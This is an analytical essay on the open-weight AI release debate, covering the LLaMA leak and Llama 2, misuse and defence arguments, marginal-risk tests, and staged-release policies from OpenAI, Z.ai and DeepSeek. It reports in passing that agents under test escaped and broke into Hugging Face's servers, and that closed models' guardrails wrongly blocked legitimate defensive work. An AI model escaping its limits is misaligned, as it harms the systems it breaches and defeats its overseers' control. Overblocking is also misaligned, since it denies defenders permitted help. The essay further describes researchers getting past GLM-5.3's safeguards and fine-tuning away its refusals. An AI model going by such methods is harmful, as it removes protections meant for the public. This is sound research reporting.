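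Two senators with staff and a reason to look for abuse would probably have mentioned any large, public case. But they were no better able to detect a careful fraudster than OpenAI was after releasing GPT-2. The record up to June 2023 is therefore evidence against a sudden and obvious wave of abuse, but it offers little evidence about whether ordinary fraud steadily increased.

The gains for research are easier to see, though not all of them came from the leak. The study of energy use and the later extraction of training text from LLaMA needed the weights, but approved researchers already had access to those. People outside universities and companies benefited most from the leak. They had little chance of approval, and they worked out how to run the models on cheap hardware. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, also mentions that some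 supporters of open research hoped the leak would push developers to build safeguards. Even after the leak, most large companies kept their models private.

Meta's access restrictions also kept out some of the researchers they were meant to admit. Dey and colleagues at Cerebras could not get LLaMA to compare with their own models, although the weights had been on public file-sharing networks for weeks. A company publishing under its own name could hardly report results from a leaked copy, especially while Meta was sending takedown notices. Anonymous users on 4chan did not have this concern, so by then the restriction mainly limited people who were willing to respect it.

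### Llama 2 and later releases

In July 2023 Meta released a second family, Llama 2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Meta's page for the models offers them to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes". People still had to request access and wait for a signed link, but Meta now asked them to accept a licence and no longer required them to be researchers.

The licence allowed commercial products but, like BLOOM's, forbade a list of harmful uses. It also forbade using the models' output to improve other companies' language models, which ruled out training those models on Llama 2's output the way Alpaca was trained on an OpenAI model's output. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Only a few of Meta's largest competitors were that big, so this clause protected Meta's business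 and had little to do with safety.

Meta had also trained a chat version of each model on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, in part to make it refuse harmful requests. This partly answered the senators' objection, at least for people who used the chat versions without modifying them. Researchers later found that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety training with cheap fine-tuning. Meta also published the base models, so someone who wanted a model that never refuses did not need to remove the safety training.

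Meta continued to offer open downloads through Llama 4, its main model family until 2026. It did not publish the weights of Llama 4's successor, Muse Spark, which Axios covered in April 2026 in *Meta debuts Muse Spark*. In August, Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg used the release to call for lower barriers to open models in the United States, according to the Hindustan Times.

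## The arguments for and against releasing weights

The same few arguments have come up in most disputes over releasing a language model since GPT-2. Opponents worry that criminals will misuse the weights, that nobody can monitor their use or take them back, and that releasing them will help rival companies and countries. Supporters want research that others can repeat, tools for people defending against attacks, and less power for a handful of companies. They often add that withholding a model is futile if others can build it. Much of the debate relied on guesswork in 2019, but by 2026 open-weight models were good enough at hacking for researchers to measure some of the predicted effects.

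### Misuse and defence

Some people want to do harm but lack the skill or money. If a model supplies part of what they lack, publishing its weights makes the harm easier. Training the model to refuse gives little protection, because anyone with the weights can cheaply fine-tune the refusals away. GPT-4chan was a mild example of such misuse. But the same model may also help people trying to prevent the harm, so the argument against release depends on which side gains more.

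Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out what decides this for published AI research. They considered:

- whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway
- how well each side can understand and apply it
- how much effort defenders can put into finding a solution
- whether an effective solution exists
- how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it

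Computer security researchers generally favour publishing software flaws, usually after giving the maker time to fix them. Attackers may already know about a flaw, and the maker can often remove it completely with a patch sent over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion without checking whether their field met the same conditions. For example, propaganda written by a language model exploits readers' trust, which can't be fixed with a patch. OpenAI offered a detector as a defence in 2019, but on a website with few synthetic posts, most of the posts it flagged would have been real.

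Hacking is closer to the original case, because defenders who use a model to find a flaw can fix it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to CBS News, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable, but their safety guardrails wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. This is the best example so far of open weights helping a defender, and the attack came from a closed developer's agents. However, the closed developers could have met the same need by giving vetted defenders less restricted versions of their models.

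The balance may be much worse in biology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that a capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver. He thinks models should be tested for this risk before release, rather than assumed to be safe or dangerous.

### What a developer loses by publishing

A developer that runs a model as a service can screen requests and close accounts. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. If those people had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, Anthropic could not have seen their requests.

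Many honest users want the privacy of running a model themselves. A hospital may prefer a model it can run on its own machines so that patients' records stay there, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts private hosting among the benefits of open weights. Monitoring also works only as well as the developer's judgement of what looks suspicious, as Hugging Face's investigators found.

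The developer also loses the chance to change its mind. It can publish a withheld model next year but cannot withdraw a published one, so waiting has some value of its own. Roughly, a delay is worthwhile if

p · H > B

where p is the probability that the delay reveals a danger serious enough to stop the release, H is the harm this would avoid, and B is the benefit people lose in the meantime. If no finding could change the developer's mind, p is zero. That is why it matters that OpenAI never said which result would have stopped it from publishing the full-size GPT-2. A delay can also be useful without stopping a release, if defenders use the time to prepare.

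### Sharing less than the weights

As models become more open along Solaiman's gradient of release, outsiders can examine them more thoroughly and more kinds of people study them, but developers have less control over the risks.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued for a middle position. Structured access requires the developer to limit who uses the model and for what, and to prevent users from getting around those limits by copying or modifying the model. A cloud service can do both, as OpenAI's API for GPT-3 did, but software on a user's own computer is much harder to protect.

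Structured access serves research poorly, since experiments like those on GPT-2 small and Pythia need the weights themselves. Even AISI, which warns about the risks of open weights, uses them for some of its own safety research. A developer could give researchers tools to inspect a model's activations on its own machines, but it would still choose who may study the model and could end their access after an embarrassing result.

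Research is a good reason to have open-weight models, but not necessarily to publish each new one. Where a strong open model already exists, another release makes possible only the research that the existing one cannot support. Researchers have done a great deal of work on Pythia, even though its largest model was small by the standards of its time.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, proposes other ways to get each benefit of open release. They suggest independent audits, paid searches for faults and special access for researchers to provide outside scrutiny, and public funding and computing power to speed up useful applications. To spread influence over AI, they suggest giving the public a say in important decisions and sharing the profits. They think most models are suitable for open release, but that the risks may outweigh the benefits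 for some highly capable future ones. Most of their alternatives require the developer's cooperation or new laws, so they would take longer to arrange than publishing weights.

The Partnership on AI, which had reviewed Salesforce's plan to release CTRL, wanted researchers to think about misuse before they finished a model. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), it asked them to describe possible harms in their papers and disclose how much computation they had used. It asked research leaders to review harms early and commend staff who pointed them out. It also asked conferences to consider harms in peer review and set up a separate process for papers that raised serious concerns. These norms help developers notice risks but don't specify when a model is too risky to publish. In 2023, the Partnership advised developers of the most advanced models to start with staged release and restricted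 access.

### Spreading power, including to rivals

If AI becomes essential to most work, the companies that control the best models could gain enormous influence. Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, sees the need to prevent this as the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, compares people with their own models to free farmers and people who depend on a company's model to serfs.

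Open weights give customers bargaining power. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. People who ran LLaMA on home computers in 2023 gained a different kind of independence, since no company could switch off or change their model.

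Releasing weights spreads the use of AI more widely than control over how it develops. People who had LLaMA's weights could not build its successor. Astral Codex Ten also distinguishes using a model from improving on it as a leading laboratory would. Training still takes computing power that few organisations have, and those organisations can stop releasing weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

Releasing weights also gives rival states access to the technology. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model to gather and process intelligence. Meta replied that its terms did not allow this use and that the model was outdated. The case shows that a foreign military's researchers will use a free model, but not that the model gave them anything they could not have built or bought.

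Withholding weights would block only one way for a rival country to gain advanced AI. Amodei is most concerned about authoritarian governments having better AI than the United States, and thinks whether they publish their models is irrelevant to this danger. He is more worried about distillation, which means training one model on another's output, as Stanford did with Alpaca, and which requires only ordinary access to a closed model. He also wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China, which he says cannot overtake the United States without them. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai trained its competitive GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, so a lack of American chips does not prevent China from building competitive models, though it may keep China behind.

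### Whether withholding achieves anything

EleutherAI justified its plan for a model like GPT-3 partly by arguing that dangerous users would obtain one anyway. This argument involves two predictions, that others can build a similar model and that somebody will publish it. By August 2019 several groups had built models similar to GPT-2, but none had published theirs. A spammer with little money has to wait for somebody to publish such a model, though a government may not.

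AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates how long open-weight models now take to match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

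AISI also tested how far the models could get in attacking a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at the time.

AISI estimated from these results that the gap was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests do not show how the models would perform against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the results probably understate their ability a little. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, likewise found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four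 months earlier.

A shorter gap strengthens the futility argument, because withholding a model gains less time. It also makes misuse a more pressing concern, because powerful tools reach the public sooner. Even a few months can be useful if defenders get access first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits (working attacks on software) by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

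The gap also depends on decisions in China, where a few companies publish most of the strongest open models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. President Xi Jinping called for both in a July 2026 speech. Developers who say that somebody else will publish a similar model are therefore making a prediction about politics as well as technology.

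### The marginal-risk test

A model that can help with a crime may add little to what people can already find online. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk and broke the assessment into steps. The table applies the first five to the release of the full-size GPT-2 in November 2019:

| Step | Full-size GPT-2 |
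|---|---|
| Name the threat | A propagandist floods social media with machine-written news articles |
| Estimate the existing risk | People already wrote such articles by hand, and could download the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and the Brown students' full-size copy |
| Identify existing defences | Spam filters, moderators and sceptical readers |
| Estimate the added risk | Readers found the text only slightly more credible than the 774-million model's; the saving in human labour was unknown |
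| Judge how easily people could defend against it | The detector was too inaccurate to use alone, but websites could also look at who was posting and when |

The final step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. For GPT-2, the main uncertainty is that OpenAI looked for misuse in public forums, so it could have missed someone who was careful to hide it.

By this test, the November release added little risk. Releasing the same weights in February 2019 would have added more, because there was no comparable public model and no detector. Nobody had yet measured how credible readers found the text, either. OpenAI could therefore have been right both to hesitate in February and to publish in November.

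Kapoor and colleagues applied their risk-assessment steps to seven studies of misuse and found the assessment incomplete in six. A typical incomplete study showed that a model could help with something harmful, but not how much existing tools already helped. The steps do not always favour release. In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little to the risk of automated hacking, but that open image generators added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people. The hacking analysis covered the models of early 2024 and needs to be repeated for those of 2026.

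### When small additions add up

If every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, each may find little added risk even as the total risk keeps growing. For example, if each release makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than before, ten releases make it about 2.6 times as likely (1.1¹⁰). GPT-2's credibility scores followed a similar pattern. The last release added little, but the last two together added more than four times as much as the last one alone.

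This is a serious objection to using marginal risk as the only test, though it is less useful to a single developer, who cannot undo the risk from models that others have published. A government, or a group of developers acting together, can consider the total risk. It can compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before language models, and set a limit that no release may exceed.

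The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered restrictions on open weights in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It assessed marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and prepare to act if the risks grew. This approach was reasonable in 2024, when hardly anyone had measured the risks well, but it relies on officials noticing an increase in risk before developers publish models that nobody can withdraw.

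### OpenAI's worst-case tests

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in sizes of about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Anyone could fine-tune the model, so testing it only as released would have revealed little about its risks. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make it as dangerous as they could before releasing it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

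In "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", OpenAI researchers used a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and tasks related to creating biological threats, and for hacking, they used practice challenges with deliberately insecure systems. They then compared the trained models with other models.

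The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. It might have slightly increased the biology capability available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance it. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to publish.

This was a much better test than OpenAI had for GPT-2. OpenAI assumed that users would modify the model, and measured the result against rival models and a level of danger it had already defined. Using a fixed level partly addresses the worry about small additions. But the testers could measure only the most dangerous version they managed to produce. OpenAI's staff probably know more about training models than most attackers, but attackers will have years to improve the model, with methods and data that did not exist in 2025.

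### The open letter of July 2026

The argument became a national political dispute after Moonshot, another Chinese company, presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land.

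The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, keep the market competitive, and let customers control their own data and improve their own models. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also think that letting more people test models may make AI safer, as it did with open-source software.

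The comparison with software is the weakest part of the letter. A programmer can read open-source code to find and correct a faulty line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can find most faults by reading them. Outsiders can find faults by testing the model, and developers can then train a better version. But the new version does not change the copies people already have, and someone who wants the faulty model for an attack has no reason to replace it.

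Anthropic did not sign the letter. In his reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because the people he feared were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter about access and customers' control, but thought that wide access could just as easily favor attackers as defenders.

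His proposal treats open and closed models alike, but it could lead to fewer open ones. If the tests include removing a model's safeguards, a closed model could pass because outsiders cannot remove them, while an equally capable open model fails. Astral Codex Ten points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so a policy of supporting only harmless open models may soon exclude the best ones. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* treats government restrictions as the greater danger, because they could slow innovation and favour one kind of developer over another.

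The companies' positions mostly suit their businesses. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and would lose sales under the export limits that Amodei wants. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers such as Revolut to open ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that Anthropic was also considering a stock-market listing. Google and OpenAI fit the pattern less clearly. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that both joined the letter although they offer mostly closed models. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to claims that outsiders can check.

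### GLM-5.3

AISI had warned that its July estimate did not show whether open models would match the latest jump in closed models' hacking ability, which came with Mythos Preview in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits for flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. On a test Anthropic designed, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Two other leading open-weight models,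 Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded.

Those two failures matter for marginal risk because they suggest that GLM-5.3 gave the public an ability that other open-weight models lacked, less than five months after Anthropic had considered that ability too dangerous for general access.

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They then largely removed the model's refusals, which outsiders cannot do to Claude because they do not have its weights. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

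Anthropic is a competitor, but other sources support its finding about the model's ability. CAISI, a US government body, published its own assessment in September and also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The American government has its own rivalry with China, but Z.ai itself advertised similar strengths. It reported a score of 84.5% on a standard test of finding known flaws, higher than two leading closed models.

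There is less evidence of what attackers have done with the model. Tom's Hardware points out that running the full version takes enormous computing power. Cost may be a weaker barrier for the smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. In one of Anthropic's tests, it combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees. However, Anthropic's researchers are experts, and a beginner may accomplish much less in 20 minutes.

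Astral Codex Ten argues for waiting instead of campaigning for a ban. Criminals already hack people every day, and if open models make this much worse, governments will step in after the first expensive attacks. Safety campaigners should therefore save their influence for dangers that give no such warning. The essay accepts that bioterrorism could be one of these, because attempts are so rare that models might improve enormously between them. A ban after a disaster would stop new releases, but copies of the model that caused it would still circulate. Waiting makes most sense where the early attacks are survivable and defenders can fix the flaws those attacks reveal.

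### The return of staged release

Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. The delay gave partners a little time to look for flaws in their systems, but two weeks is short for repairing widely used software, and much shorter than the nine months OpenAI had taken to release a model that could only write text.

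*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, proposes a longer process that considers both how dangerous a model is and how well prepared the rest of society is for it. OpenAI released models of increasing size in 2019, whereas Thinking Machines would gradually widen access to a single model. Possible stages before publication include a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's machines and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option the evidence supports. A model that is too risky to publish today could become safe enough once defences improve.

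Thinking Machines had recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned the models to look for their worst-case abilities, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that they were unlikely to add such risk. One of the stages the company proposes, fine-tuning as a service, is a product it already sells.

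DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese publishers of open weights, followed with a risk policy on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, describes it. DeepSeek will assess the release of weights separately from its website and API, and test any model it plans to publish without the safeguards that protect the online service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek will place the model in one of three tiers:

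| Tier | Ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best closed ones | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best models available through controlled services | Committee approval, and evidence that the remaining risk is well below a red line |

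The boundary between L1 and L2 will move up whenever anyone publishes a stronger model, so a model that needs the committee's approval one month might not need it the next. DeepSeek's red lines are meant to limit this shift, provided that they stay fixed while the tiers move. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. The policy will first be tested when the committee has to decide whether to hold back a model that the company wants to publish.
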